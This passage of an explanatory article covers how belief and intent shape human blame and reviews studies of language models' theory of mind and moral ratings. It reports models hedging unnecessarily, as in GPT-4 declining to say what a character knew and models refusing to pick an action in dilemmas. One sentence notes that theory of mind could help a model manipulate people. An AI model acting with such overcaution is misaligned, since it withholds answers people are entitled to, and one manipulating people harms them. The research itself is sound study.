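# Moral judgement by language models and the role of other people's beliefs and intentions

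## How beliefs and intentions enter human moral judgement

Moral judgement is the evaluation of acts as right or wrong and of people as deserving praise, blame or punishment. In humans it draws heavily on theory of mind, the ability to attribute beliefs, desires and intentions to others and to use them to predict or judge what they do. Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, also give moral verdicts when asked. A moral verdict is any stated judgement that an act is wrong, or that a person is to blame, responsible or deserving of punishment. A model's verdicts may not depend on what the person being judged believed and intended. Even if they do, the model may not have worked out that person's state of mind in any sense. Researchers mostly take their stories and rating scales from experiments on people and compare the models' answers with the human ones.

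In one widely used story, a woman called Grace is touring a chemical factory with a friend and stops to pour coffee for them both. She spoons white powder from a container beside the coffee into her friend's cup. The container is labelled "sugar" in some versions and "toxic" in others, and Grace believes the label, which may be right or wrong. The friend drinks the coffee and either dies or is unharmed. What the agent (the person whose act is being judged) thinks she is doing usually matches what she brings about. Young, Cushman and colleagues (2007), in *The neural basis of the interaction between theory of mind and moral judgment*, used stories of this form to separate the two.

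Two beliefs and two outcomes make four cases. In two of them, Grace holds a false belief, one that the story shows to be untrue but that she has no reason to doubt. If she mistakes poison for sugar, the result is an accidental harm, a bad outcome caused by someone who did not believe harm would follow. If she mistakes sugar for poison, her act is an attempted harm, one meant to cause harm that causes none. In *Innocent intentions*, Young and Saxe (2009) gave 24 stories of this kind to 15 adults aged 18 to 22. Each adult saw one version of each story and had four seconds to rate how much blame the agent deserved, from 1 (none) to 4 (a lot). The table gives the mean ratings across all the stories, using Grace's story as the example.

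| | The powder is sugar, and nobody is hurt | The powder is poison, and the friend dies |
|---|---|---|
| **Grace believes it is sugar** | Neutral act: 1.5 | Accidental harm: 2.1 |
| **Grace believes it is poison** | Attempted harm: 2.9 | Intentional harm: 3.7 |

People blame a failed poisoning more than an accidental death. Young and Waytz (2013), in *Mind attribution is for morality*, describe this ordering as almost universal across studies with similar stories. In the table, changing the belief from innocent to guilty adds about 1.5 points of blame on average, and changing the outcome from harmless to harmful adds about 0.7. Young and Saxe found no interaction between the two effects, so they add up. The outcome therefore counts about half as much as the belief, although Grace has no control over it once she has trusted the label. Philosophers use the term moral luck for cases where a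 moral verdict depends on outcomes the agent did not control. The exact values come from only fifteen young adults in a brain scanner, so they are less reliable than the ordering.

### What goes into a verdict, and which verdict

A belief is what a person takes to be true, and a desire is what she wants to happen. An intention is a determination to act in a certain way, and it is based on beliefs. Moran, Young and colleagues (2011), in *Impaired theory of mind for moral judgment in high-functioning autism*, give the example of someone who believes that it will rain tomorrow and therefore intends to bring an umbrella. In the Grace story, belief and intention always change together. If Grace thinks the powder is sugar, she can only be intending to sweeten the coffee, so we cannot tell from a blame rating whether the reader was responding to her belief or her intention.

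A person's desires can affect how others judge an act, even when those desires don't change what happens. Young and Waytz describe a 2006 experiment by Woolfolk, Doris and Darley in which Bill is on a plane with his wife and his best friend Frank, who have been having an affair. Hijackers tell Bill that unless he shoots Frank, they will kill both men and the other passengers. In one version Bill has forgiven the pair and obeys in horror, while in another he wants Frank dead and welcomes the chance. Readers held the vengeful Bill more responsible for the death and judged the killing more wrong, although the hijackers forced him to shoot in both versions.

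The terms for moral verdicts also need to be distinguished, because people answer questions about them differently even though everyday speech blurs several of them. Wrongness is a property of an act, while blame is directed at a person for the act or its consequences. To hold someone responsible for an event is to say that she must answer for it, and punishment is the penalty she ought to receive for it. Negligence is a failure to foresee or prevent a harm that a careful person would have foreseen or prevented.

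In a set of experiments in 2008, the psychologist Fiery Cushman found that people called an act wrong chiefly to the extent that the agent desired harm and believed it would occur, whether or not it did (summarised in Kupfer, Fessler and colleagues, 2026, *Mental states*). Blame and punishment also rose with the harm actually done. *The development of intent-based moral judgment* (Cushman, Sheketoff and colleagues, 2013) illustrates the difference with two nannies who each thoughtlessly leave an infant in a locked car on a hot day. The child is fine in one car, where the vents happen to stay open, but dies in the other, where they close. People tend to find the two acts equally wrong but would punish the second nanny much more. The difference is one of degree, though, since Young and Waytz note that the agent's belief about whether harm would follow was the dominant influence on every kind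 of judgement Cushman measured, including punishment.

Cushman proposes that people use two processes in parallel. One starts from a harmful outcome and traces who caused it, and the other considers what the agent believed and intended. Judgements of wrongness depend only on the analysis of mental states, while judgements of blame and punishment depend on both analyses. In older theories, an observer uses a single process that combines cause and intention before reaching a verdict, so the two kinds of information would not conflict.

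Cushman and colleagues offer some evidence that the analysis of causes and the analysis of intentions do conflict. Suppose that a man shoots at his victim and misses, and lightning then kills the victim. People blame and punish the shooter less than they would if the victim had lived. Apparently the death makes people look for its cause, and when they find that the shooter did not cause it, they pay less attention to his intention to murder. Cushman calls this blame blocking. A single process does not easily explain it, since the shooter's intention is the same whether or not the victim dies. Brain imaging provides further evidence of conflict. Regions that researchers associate with cognitive conflict are more active when people judge accidental harms than when they judge intentional ones. These regions are no more active for attempted harms than for neutral acts, as the theory predicts,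 because neither has a harmful outcome whose cause people need to find.

A rival explanation is that outcomes affect moral judgement by changing what people infer about the agent's mind. According to Young and Waytz, readers think Grace's false belief is less reasonable when her friend dies than when nothing happens, and they blame her more for that reason. They may doubt, for example, that she should have trusted a label on white powder in a chemical factory. On this view, much of the apparent response to the outcome is a judgement of negligence made with hindsight. Kupfer and colleagues report that Kneer and Machery found both an indirect and a direct effect in 2019. Severe harms led observers to infer more carelessness, and observers also imposed stiffer penalties when the analysis held perceived carelessness constant. This direct effect leaves room for the separate outcome process in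 Cushman's theory, which would be unnecessary if inferred carelessness explained everything. The question put to readers also matters a great deal, because outcomes have their strongest direct effect on punishment.

Other researchers have argued that a bad outcome makes observers want to condemn the person who caused it, and that they then adjust the mental states they attribute to that person to fit. Mark Alicke found that people ascribed worse states of mind to a driver who caused an accident while speeding home to hide cocaine than to one speeding home to hide an anniversary present. Joshua Knobe found that people call a foreseen side effect intentional when it is harmful but not when it is helpful. Kupfer and colleagues point out that, as a general theory of outcome effects, this account does not easily explain why a harmful outcome should raise blame and punishment without affecting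 judgements of wrongness.

Bertram Malle, Steve Guglielmo and Andrew Monroe included negligence in the theory of blame they published in 2014. They describe blame as the end of a series of steps. An observer notices that something bad has happened or that someone has broken a norm, and then decides whether a person caused it. If so, the observer considers whether that person acted intentionally. If the act was intentional, the observer considers the person's reasons, and a good reason lowers the blame, as when a surgeon cuts a patient open. If the act was unintentional, the observer considers whether the person had an obligation to prevent the harm, and then whether the person could have prevented it.

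When Grace mistook poison for sugar, she caused a death without intending to. She had an obligation not to poison anyone, so her blame depends on whether she could have known better, and readers who think she could have checked will blame her somewhat. Two people can therefore agree about what Grace believed and still blame her differently, because they disagree about what she should have believed.

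### Having a theory of mind and using it

A person can know what Grace believes without letting it count in her favour. Explicit theory of mind is the ability to state correctly, when asked, what someone knows or believes. Applied theory of mind is using that belief, unprompted, to predict or judge the person's behaviour. Studies of children, of autistic adults and of people whose brain activity experimenters have altered all suggest that people can have the explicit ability but use it only weakly in moral judgement.

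The standard test of the explicit ability is the false-belief task. A child watches a character put an object somewhere and leave, then sees the object move while the character is away. To pass, the child has to predict that the character will look in the old place, which children can generally do at four or five. Young and Waytz report that children do not fully forgive accidents until about seven. A five-year-old who passes the task may still judge an accidental poisoner as harshly as a deliberate one. In an example that Moran and colleagues cite, four-year-olds think it naughtier to misdirect a lost traveller by mistake while trying to help than to try to misdirect him and fail. Young and Saxe (2008) took such findings as a sign that mature moral judgement needs several distinct cognitive achievements.

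Cushman and colleagues studied what changes in those years. They told children aged four to eight about Cliff, who throws a ball at his mother's mirror but misses and lands it in the box where it belongs, and about Jack, who aims for the box and breaks the mirror. Then they asked whether each boy was bad or naughty and whether he deserved punishment. The children began to consider intent in their judgements of naughtiness first, and these then constrained their judgements of punishment. If children only needed a better grasp of other minds, or more self-control in weighing two facts at once, both kinds of judgement should have shifted from outcome to intent together. Cushman and colleagues conclude that children acquire a new concept of wrongness during this period that concerns the act and the mental states behind it.

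Kupfer and colleagues suggest instead that young children may understand the intention but care more about whether the agent was careful. They cite studies in which children judged accidents more harshly when the agent had been careless. A child who judges mainly by the outcome may therefore have understood what the agent believed and thought it a poor excuse.

Adults can show the same gap. Moran and colleagues gave a false-belief test to 13 autistic adults, whose average IQ was 120, and 13 comparison adults. The two groups did equally well, with about 93 per cent correct overall. The same autistic adults and 15 new comparison participants then judged how permissible the acts were in stories with the four cases of the table. The autistic adults judged accidents less permissible than the comparison group did, but the groups did not differ reliably on neutral acts, attempted harms or intentional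 harms. The comparison group thought attempted harm clearly worse than accidental harm, while the autistic group did not reliably distinguish them.

Moran and colleagues interpret this as a weakness in integrating beliefs with outcomes, which doesn't show up in simpler tests because adults can learn to get round them. *The Neural Systems of Forgiveness* describes an imaging study that is consistent with this interpretation. In non-autistic adults, stories of intentional and accidental harm produced different spatial patterns of activity in a region that neuroscientists link to theory of mind, and people whose patterns differed more forgave accidents more readily. The researchers found no such difference in autistic adults. However, the samples are small, and Moran and colleagues say that their moral questions have no correct answers. Kupfer and colleagues add that autistic people judge by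 intent much as others do when the story makes the mental state highly salient, which is evidence against a complete inability to do so.

The region is the right temporoparietal junction, which lies above and behind the right ear. Among the 15 adults who supplied the ratings in the table, those with more activity there while judging accidents assigned less blame for them (a correlation of −0.66). The other three cases showed no such relation. A correlation doesn't show which of the two influences the other, so Young, Camprodon and colleagues (2010), in *Disruption of the right temporoparietal junction with transcranial magnetic stimulation*, interfered with the region directly. They located it in each volunteer with a scan, then briefly disrupted it with magnetic pulses applied through the skull. The pulses came before the moral judgement in one experiment and during it in another. In both,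 the volunteers relied less on the agent's mental state than they did when the pulses went to a control site. The effect was most striking for attempted harms, such as Grace trying and failing to kill her friend, which the volunteers judged more permissible even though the story stated her belief as plainly as before.

Stimulation can also make beliefs count for more. In *Increasing the role of belief information in moral judgments*, volunteers who received a weak electrical current meant to make the same region more excitable assigned less blame for accidents. Both results fit the idea that the region helps give beliefs their weight, but the pulses mainly changed judgements of attempts, while the current changed only judgements of accidents. The abstract of *Rapid rTPJ-driven cortical interactions encode malicious intentions during implicit moral evaluation* (2026) still describes the underlying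 neural dynamics as debated.

Kupfer and colleagues describe experiments in which people judged harms while a second task took up part of their attention. Participants could still tell whether a harm was intentional or accidental, but they condemned accidents more harshly than people without the second task did. The second task did not affect their judgements of attempted harms. Excusing an accident seems to take an effort that condemning an attempt does not, presumably because the innocent belief has to outweigh a death described in the scenario.

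Patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, an area behind the forehead that supports emotional responses, judge attempted harms more permissible than accidental ones. Young and Waytz suggest that these patients understand the plan to kill but feel nothing about it when nobody is hurt.

### Where intent counts for less

The ratings in the table come from stories about physical harm. Young and Saxe (2011), in *When ignorance is no excuse*, compared such stories with purity violations, which are breaches of norms about sex and food that need not have a victim. Each of 241 online participants rated the wrongness of one act from 1 to 7. Deliberate acts received similar ratings: 6.68 for harming someone, 6.03 for incest and 6.29 for eating or drinking something taboo. Ratings for accidental acts differed more, at 2.05 for unknowingly harming someone, 4.24 for unknowingly sleeping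 with a relative and 5.28 for unknowingly consuming dog meat or urine. Ratings were thus more than four and a half points lower for accidental than for deliberate harm, but about one point lower for accidentally consuming something taboo.

Dungan and Young (2019) still treated this difference as established in *Asking 'why?' enhances theory of mind when evaluating harm*. But according to Kupfer and colleagues, newer studies that match the information about intent across the two kinds of story find that mental states count equally in both, and a study in Iran, where purity has great moral importance, found the same. They suggest that earlier researchers confused two reactions. People may well feel disgust at an act regardless of intention, as they feel horror at a stabbing, but still consider intention when they morally judge the person who did it. Tom Kupfer is an author of both the review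 and some of the newer studies. Young and Saxe, however, had checked whether readers attributed more control, knowledge or intent to the person who committed incest by accident, and found that they did not. The exception for purity is no longer settled, but it is too early to call it an error.

Societies also differ in how much weight they give to intent. Barrett and colleagues (2016), as summarised by Kupfer and colleagues, compared two communities in the global North, one in Los Angeles and one in rural Ukraine, with eight small-scale societies in the global South. Participants in the two northern communities gave more attention to mental states. Anthropologists have long described Pacific societies whose members hold that nobody can really know another person's thoughts, and whose disputes focus on what people did and the consequences.

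Judgements varied with the kind of case in every society that Barrett and colleagues studied, so the finding does not divide societies into those that consider people's mental states and those that do not. The Turkana, herders who raid for cattle, openly discuss whether a man deserted a raid out of cowardice before they punish him. The finding does mean that "the human pattern" is often only the pattern among the people whom psychologists have found easiest to recruit.

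Within a single society there is a good deal of variation too. Kupfer and colleagues collect cases from several literatures:

- American partisans reduced their blame less for a wrongdoer from the other side than for one of their own when they learned that a violation was accidental or had a good reason behind it.
- People between about 60 and 90 condemn accidents more than younger adults do, and they infer more negligence.
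- Praise depends less on intent than blame does. People reduce blame sharply when a bad outcome was beyond the agent's control, but they do not reduce praise in the same way for a good one.
- Criminal law usually requires a guilty mind, but for some offences it imposes strict liability, under which a court can convict with little or no proof of what the accused was thinking. English civil law holds a learner driver to the standard of a qualified one.

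Kupfer and colleagues explain all this as a trade-off. Working out what someone was thinking takes effort and may go wrong, so people do it when accuracy matters enough, for instance when deciding whom to trust as a partner, and otherwise judge by outcomes. Strict liability for minor traffic offences seems to fit this account. But Kupfer and colleagues built the account from the same cases it explains, and they acknowledge that one important link, between closeness to a wrongdoer and the mental states observers attribute to him, still lacks direct tests.

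### How a language model arrives at a rating

A language model comes to its verdicts by another route. It is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. The model takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for every token that might come next. During pre-training, developers run it over an enormous body of text and adjust the parameters to make the actual next token more probable. For a text of tokens x₁ to x_T, they reduce the quantity

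−Σ log p(x_t | x₁, …, x_{t−1}),

which is large whenever the model gave a low probability to what the writer in fact wrote. No step in this process instructs the model about blame. The text does include novels, court reports, quarrels on internet forums and a good many psychology papers, and in all of these, people excuse accidents and condemn attempts.

After pre-training, a model continues text but does not reliably answer questions. Post-training teaches it to follow instructions and respond acceptably. Developers typically show it examples of good answers, then have people, or other models working from written principles, choose the better of two answers. They use those preferences to make the favoured kind of answer more probable. Many recent models also go through reinforcement learning on problems with checkable solutions, and write out reasoning before they answer. A chatbot's moral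 verdict may therefore reflect both how people write about blame and what its developers and their raters thought a good answer should look like.

An experimenter gets a rating by putting the Grace story into the prompt with a question such as "How much blame does Grace deserve, from 1 to 4?" The model assigns a probability to each possible next token, including the four numerals, and the software usually draws one token at random according to those probabilities. Suppose the probabilities are 0.1 for "1", 0.6 for "2" and 0.3 for "3". A single run will most likely return a 2, but about three runs in ten will return a 3. The expected rating is Σ k·p(k), here 0.1 × 1 + 0.6 × 2 + 0.3 × 3 = 2.2. If the developer does not disclose the probabilities, the experimenter can estimate the expected rating by asking the question many times and averaging the answers.

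If the model reasons in writing first, the probabilities for the numerals depend on the reasoning it produced on that run. The spread of answers over repeated runs therefore describes one model's uncertainty about one wording, whereas the standard deviation in a human study describes how much people differ. When developers publish a model's parameters, researchers can also examine its activations, the intermediate numbers the network computes between prompt and answer, for signs of what Grace believes.

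## The view that models have learned to judge by intent

The most optimistic view is that a language model can learn the human pattern of moral judgement from text alone, including the weight people give to intent. The argument combines claims from several researchers:

1. Human writing is full of excuses, accusations and motives.
2. A model predicts this writing better if it keeps track of what the people in it believe and intend.
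3. Training rewards better predictions, so models come to track beliefs and intentions, and to rate acts much as people do.

Kosinski (2023), in *Evaluating Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks*, suggests that a language model could acquire theory of mind, without anyone designing it, by training on enough sentences like "Virginie believes that Floriane thinks that Akasha is happy". To interpret such a sentence, a reader has to grasp that people have mental states, that these differ from person to person and that they can be false. He suggests that children may acquire theory of mind in a similar way. People with better language skills tend to have better theory of mind, and people who had very little exposure to language develop it late.

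An invented example shows how training could reward attention to beliefs. Take a set of stories in which a woman serves poisoned coffee and her friend dies. In half of them she thought the poison was sugar. Suppose that the family forgives her in 80 per cent of the innocent stories and 10 per cent of the guilty ones. A model that ignores her belief can do no better than give forgiveness a probability of 0.45 every time. Its average loss, the quantity that pre-training reduces, is then 0.99 bits per story. A model that takes her belief into account can predict 0.8 or 0.1 as appropriate, and its average loss is 0.60 bits. In general, if X is the text to be predicted, O the outcome and B the agent's belief, the saving is

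I(X; B | O) = H(X | O) − H(X | O, B),

where H is the average uncertainty that remains. The saving is zero only if the belief gives no further information about how people react, and the human studies show that it gives a great deal. However, a model can make the same saving with any cue that separates innocent stories from guilty ones, such as the phrase "she thought it was". The second premise is therefore weaker than it looks, and its defenders need evidence that models do more than pick up such cues.

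### Evidence that models attribute beliefs

Kosinski tested for this with false-belief tasks. In one story, a bag contains popcorn but its label says "chocolate". Sam has never seen the bag before, and she reads the label without looking inside. The model completes one sentence about what Sam sees when she opens the bag, where the correct word is "popcorn", and another about what she tells a friend she has found, where it is "chocolate". Like Grace with her mislabelled powder, Sam is misled by a label, but nobody is hurt in her story. Kosinski also used the standard test with a moved object, in one case a cat.

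The 20 stories of each kind were all newly written. Each came with three control versions in which the character's belief is true, for instance because Sam looks into the bag. Kosinski then swapped the key words in all four versions, so that the bag held chocolate and was labelled "popcorn". A model solved a task only if it completed all 16 sentences correctly. A model that guessed between the two words would succeed once in 65,536 attempts, and one that always assumed the character was wrong would fail the controls.

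The June 2023 version of GPT-4 solved 75 per cent of the tasks, about as many as six-year-old children solve in ordinary false-belief tests. It did better on mislabelled containers (90 per cent) than on moved objects (60 per cent). The older GPT-3.5 solved 20 per cent, and the smallest models solved none. A GPT-3 model from November 2022 had solved 90 per cent of the tasks in an earlier version of the study, but its score fell to 60 per cent when Kosinski revised the stories and to 20 per cent when he added the controls. Most of its apparent success had therefore not depended on following what the character knew. GPT-4's score fell only from 95 to 75 per cent, which is better evidence for the view than the final score alone.

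In *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans*, Strachan, Albergo and colleagues (2024) used a wider set of tests, which covered false beliefs, irony, hints, faux pas and "strange stories" about things such as misdirection. They ran each test 15 times on each model, in separate chats, and compared the results with those of 250 people. Follow-up experiments brought the total to 1,907 people. Models and people were both near perfect on false beliefs. GPT-4 did better than people on irony, hints and strange stories. Its scores did not reliably differ between published items and new ones the researchers had written, so it had probably not just memorised the answers. The GPT models did poorly on altered versions of the false-belief stories, although people also failed half of them.

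Moral judgement sometimes requires beliefs about beliefs. To blame someone for telling a friend's secret, we need to think that she knew her friend trusted her to keep it. Street, Siy and colleagues tested this kind of reasoning in *LLMs achieve adult human performance on higher-order theory of mind tasks* (2024), using seven new short stories and 140 true-or-false statements. Half of the statements were about facts in the stories and half were about mental states. The researchers count the orders of a mental-state statement from the reader's own thought, so "I think you believe that she knows" is third-order, and their statements went up to the sixth order. They collected 29,259 responses from people in the UK, each of whom judged a single statement.

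GPT-4 was right on 89 per cent of the mental-state statements, and people were right on 90 per cent. Street and colleagues based the human figure on the majority answer to each statement, which cancels out many individual mistakes, so it doesn't show how accurate a typical person is. They claim in their abstract that GPT-4 exceeded adults at the sixth order, where it scored 93 per cent and people scored 82, but the difference was not significant in their own statistical test. The only significant difference was at the fifth order, where people scored 98 per cent and GPT-4 scored 82.

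The same study bears on whether text alone is enough. Google's PaLM was right on 59 per cent of the mental-state statements, while Flan-PaLM, the same model with additional training to follow instructions, was right on 84 per cent. Street and colleagues suggest that a large model may have a potential for theory of mind that only this further training brings out. But PaLM was also right on only 60 per cent of the factual statements, which required no theory of mind, and it marked more statements true when the question offered "true" before "false", so it seems to have been bad at answering questions in general. The additional training may therefore have taught it how to answer, after pre-training had already taught it about minds. That would support the optimistic view, but the experiment cannot distinguish this explanation from the one Street and colleagues suggest.

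Other comparisons with people have been less favourable. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the field, describes work in which GPT-4 scored about ten percentage points below people on every theory-of-mind task. However, *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (2025) cites a 2023 study by Moghaddam and Honey in which GPT-4 correctly answered every question about the stories that neuroscientists use to locate theory-of-mind regions in the brain, when the prompt included worked examples.

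GPT-4 was the strongest model overall in the studies by Kosinski, Strachan and colleagues, and Street and colleagues. Its scores probably understate what models can do in 2026, but they establish that by 2023 the best model could usually state what a character in a short story believed. This ability is explicit theory of mind, and the argument holds only if models use it when they make moral judgements.

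### Reluctance to say what someone knew

GPT-4 did worse than people on only one of the tests that Strachan and colleagues used, the faux pas test, and the reason matters for blame. A faux pas is a remark that offends because the speaker does not know something. In one story, Jill has just put up new curtains in her new house. Her friend Lisa calls them horrible and says she hopes Jill will replace them. The test asks whether anyone said something they should not have said, and then whether Lisa knew that the curtains were new, where only "no" is scored as correct.

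GPT-4 scored well below people on this last question, and GPT-3.5 got it wrong almost every time. Both models recognised that the remark would hurt Jill. When they answered incorrectly about Lisa, they nearly always said that the story did not give enough information. Only two of 349 responses said that the speaker did know.

Strachan and colleagues considered three explanations. GPT-4 might have failed to infer what Lisa knew, it might have found several possibilities but been unable to rank them, or it might have found the most likely one but not committed to it. To test these, they asked GPT-4 whether it was *more likely* that Lisa knew or that she didn't. It then answered correctly every time, which would have been unlikely if either of the first two explanations were correct.

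The speaker is ignorant in every story in the original faux pas test, so a model that always answered "didn't know" would get full marks. The researchers wrote new stories in which the remark suggested that the speaker knew, that she didn't, or neither. GPT-4's answers shifted in the right direction both when the story suggested knowledge and when it suggested ignorance. LLaMA2-70B, an open model from Meta that had beaten people on the original test, gave much the same answers whether the story suggested knowledge or gave no hint. Its high score had probably come from a habit of answering that the speaker didn't know. When the story gave no hint, GPT-4 was unsure in 42 of 90 responses, and people were unsure in 28 of 303.

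Strachan and colleagues call GPT-4's behaviour hyperconservatism. They suggest that it comes from measures to stop models making unsupported claims, though they did not test this. Neuman, Coleman and Shah found similar caution in *Analyzing the Ethical Logic of Eight Large Language Models* (2025), where they gave classic moral dilemmas to models including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. Several models at first declined to endorse any action, but they rarely avoided a choice when the prompt insisted on one. Neuman and colleagues tentatively trace the caution to post-training and the models' familiarity with moral philosophy to pre-training. Their dilemmas did not vary what anyone believed, so the results do not show whether newer models still hesitate over faux pas.

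To blame someone, we have to decide what they knew. Deciding whether an act was intentional is an early step in the theory of Malle, Guglielmo and Monroe, and we can't tell whether Lisa insulted Jill or made an innocent mistake without deciding whether she knew about the new curtains. A model could therefore infer that Lisa probably didn't know, without being certain enough to excuse her. This should matter little in the Grace stories, which state Grace's belief outright, and more in real disputes, where people seldom agree about who knew what. Reluctance to decide is sometimes reasonable, though. The story never says that Lisa was unaware of the new curtains, and a juror would be right to ask for more evidence.

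### Evidence that models rate acts as people do

The best-known evidence on moral ratings comes from Dillion, Tandon and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI language models replace human participants?* They took 464 short scenarios from five published papers, ranging from yelling at a server to saving someone from being hit by a car. They gave GPT-3.5 another 16 examples, then had it rate each scenario from −4 (very immoral) to 4 (very moral). Its ratings correlated with average human ratings at 0.95, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship. The researchers broke down one set of scenarios by gender and age, and the correlation was above 0.93 for every group. They also checked that the model had not simply memorised the scenarios.

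Dillion and colleagues had expected GPT-3.5 to do badly, and they describe the result as "just one anecdote". They suggest that moral judgements may be unusually easy to predict because they depend heavily on a few features that a model can readily detect in text, such as an intentional agent, damage and a vulnerable victim. The model did worse where intuitions compete. People condemned coaches who rooted for the opposing team, but GPT-3.5 did not, and it judged killing enemies in war more harshly than people did.

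For our purposes, a more serious limitation of the correlation is that descriptions of acts such as yelling at a server or saving a stranger from a car already imply the intention. A model could rate such acts almost perfectly without weighing an innocent belief against a terrible outcome. The scenarios also range from admirable to appalling, so a model that gets the broad order right will achieve a high correlation even if it misjudges a minority of cases in which belief and outcome conflict.

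*LLMs Can Better Capture Human Judgments* (Dillion, Liu and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing intent. It used 72 of the original scenarios and a new version of each, which changed features such as the help or harm caused, the vulnerability of the person affected and the agent's intention. A sample of 727 people, representative of the United States in age, gender and ethnicity, rated the scenarios. Across all 144 scenarios, the correlation between the model's ratings and people's was 0.93 for GPT-3.5 and 0.97 for GPT-5 (August 2025 version). The four models tested had correlations of 0.97 to 0.98 on the old scenarios and 0.89 to 0.95 on the new ones. Their average error was not reliably larger on the new scenarios, which is hard to explain if they had only memorised published items.

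A model's ratings can correlate highly with people's ratings and still differ from them. The correlation could stay high, for example, if the model rated every bad act one point too low. The mean squared errors in the 2026 study imply a typical error of about 1.4 points for GPT-3.5 and one point for GPT-5, on a scale eight points long. Qwen-3-32B, a much smaller open model, had a typical error of about 0.75 points. By comparison, the average ratings from two random halves of the human sample differed by about 0.23 points. GPT-5 orders acts very much as Americans do, but its ratings are further from the American average than the two halves' ratings are from each other.

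The study is also a reply to *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025), which reports much worse agreement on reworded moral scenarios. The study is at best suggestive evidence about intent, because its main results combine all the kinds of change. A model could respond well to added harm and badly to a changed intention and still do well overall.

### From theory of mind to moral judgement

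Winnie Street, a researcher at Google, connects the two kinds of evidence in *LLM Theory of Mind and Alignment* (2024). She starts from findings that people consider the beliefs and desires behind an act when they hold someone responsible for a wrong, and consider the feelings of those involved when they judge a dilemma. She finds it plausible that a model able to infer these mental states would be better placed to judge as people do. Such a model might suggest that a user not hold a grudge against a friend who unintentionally left them off an invitation list. It might also refuse to explain how to make a dangerous chemical if it inferred that the user had a malicious purpose.

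Street presents this as an opportunity and doesn't claim that models already work this way. The benefit depends on whether a model's inferences are accurate and whether it responds to them appropriately. She notes that the same ability could help a model to manipulate people. She adds that a model that learned from human writing might share the tendency Knobe found to call an act intentional because its result was bad. Its verdicts would then agree better with ours, but we might prefer a model without this bias, since courts often attach guilt to intent.

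Even if models attribute beliefs well and rate most acts as people do, their ratings may not depend on the beliefs they attribute. Young children and autistic adults can pass false-belief tests and still judge accidental harm harshly. The two abilities need to be tested together, on cases such as the four Grace stories.

Street does not say what her argument implies for accidental and attempted harm, but a prediction follows from the three premises. In the ratings that Young and Saxe collected, attempted harm drew 0.8 points more blame than accidental harm. In a design with two beliefs and two outcomes, this difference equals the average effect of belief minus the average effect of outcome, so a positive difference means that belief affects blame more than outcome does. If models have learned the human pattern, they should blame a failed poisoner clearly more than an accidental one, and an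 accidental one a little more than someone who neither intended nor caused harm.

The view also predicts that outcomes should affect a model's answers about punishment more than its answers about wrongness, as they do in people. Dillion and colleagues warned in 2023 that models are likely to be most accurate about Western English speakers, who wrote much of the training text, and cannot stand in for people such as the Hadza of Tanzania. A model should therefore weigh intent more like people in Los Angeles than like people in societies that pay less attention to mental states.

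It would count heavily against the view if a strong model correctly reported that Grace thought the powder was sugar but blamed her as much as if she had known it was poison. The model would have explicit theory of mind without applied theory of mind, and the third premise would fail for moral judgement however well the model did on false-belief tests. The view would also be weakened if verdicts stayed the same when an experimenter changed only Grace's belief, or if they shifted when the wording changed but her belief and the outcome did not. Such failures would be more damaging in the strongest current models than in GPT-3.5 because, on this view, models should improve as they get better at predicting text.

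A model could also differ from people in the opposite direction, by giving Grace no blame for the accidental death. It would then be judging by intent more strictly than people do. That would support the claim that models use intent, but count against the claim that they have copied the human pattern. It might also suggest that the difference comes from post-training.

Kosinski argues that failures can never prove that a model lacks theory of mind, since any failure may have another cause. For example, a model that makes a mistake about a transparent container may not understand transparency. This argument fairly defends the claim that a model has theory of mind in some form. It gives much less support to the claim that models judge as people do, because that claim is about the verdicts models usually give, and it would be refuted if those verdicts consistently differed from people's.

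## The view that models match verdicts without modelling the person judged

A model could give the same verdicts as people without working out what the person it judges believed or wanted. On this view, it has learned which words in a story usually go with forgiveness and which with blame, and it bases its ratings on those words. Such a model would still do well on familiar false-belief tasks, and its ratings would correlate with human ones.

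In *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, Jennifer Hu, Felix Sosa and Tomer Ullman argue that researchers disagree about theory of mind in models partly because they mean two different things by it. Some mean behaviour matching, where a model attributes the same mental states as people do when it reads about the same action. Others mean computation matching, where the model also uses the same procedure as people to get from the action to the mental state. A model could give the same answers as people in every case tested while using a different procedure.

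Hu, Sosa and Ullman worry that companies improve their models' scores by training them on published failures, which they call "training away". They compare this to a program that returns 35 for 5 × 7 by looking it up in a stored table, without multiplying anything. If its programmers add each problem it fails to the table, its score rises but its method stays the same.

They also point out that psychologists disagree about what f is in humans. People may reason backwards from an action using a theory of how minds produce actions, imagine what they would do themselves, or read mental states fairly directly from visible features.

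The procedure matters for blame because two procedures that agree on the standard stories can disagree on others. *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (2026) distinguishes associative theory of mind, which is predicting behaviour from cues about mental states, from causal theory of mind, which is understanding mental states as causes of behaviour. Suppose a model has learned only that "she thought it was sugar" tends to accompany a lenient verdict. It will excuse Grace when the label misled her, as people do. But if Grace filled the container with poison, wrote the "sugar" label herself, and afterwards says she thought it was sugar, the model may excuse her again, whereas anyone who understands where beliefs come from will doubt her. This weakness would matter in practice because people accused of wrongdoing often say that they didn't know.

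### Small changes in wording

If models' ratings depend on wording more than meaning, a change that keeps most of the words but reverses the meaning should affect people's ratings much more than models'. Sarah Schröder and colleagues tested this prediction in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*. They took 30 of the scenarios on which GPT-3.5 had closely matched human ratings in 2023 and wrote a second version of each with similar wording but a different meaning, sometimes by changing only one letter. In the final sample, 374 people in the United States each rated either the original or the reworded scenarios from −4 (extremely unethical) to 4 (extremely ethical).

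GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini, Meta's open model Llama-3.1-70B, and Centaur each rated both sets ten times. Centaur is the same Llama model with further training on about ten million human answers from 160 psychology experiments. People and models received the same instructions, which warned them that some of the behaviour would seem bizarre and that surprising words were not errors.

In one scenario, a person works on a campaign to release wrongfully convicted prisoners. People rated this 2.60 on average. When the prisoners were *rightfully* convicted, the average fell to −1.35. GPT-4o-mini rated the first campaign 3.86 and the second 3.81. The table shows the results for all 30 scenarios.

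| | Correlation with people, original wording | Correlation with people, new wording | Average change in rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | | | 2.20 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.97 | 0.46 | 0.75 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.99 | 0.53 | 0.42 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.99 | 0.64 | 1.18 |
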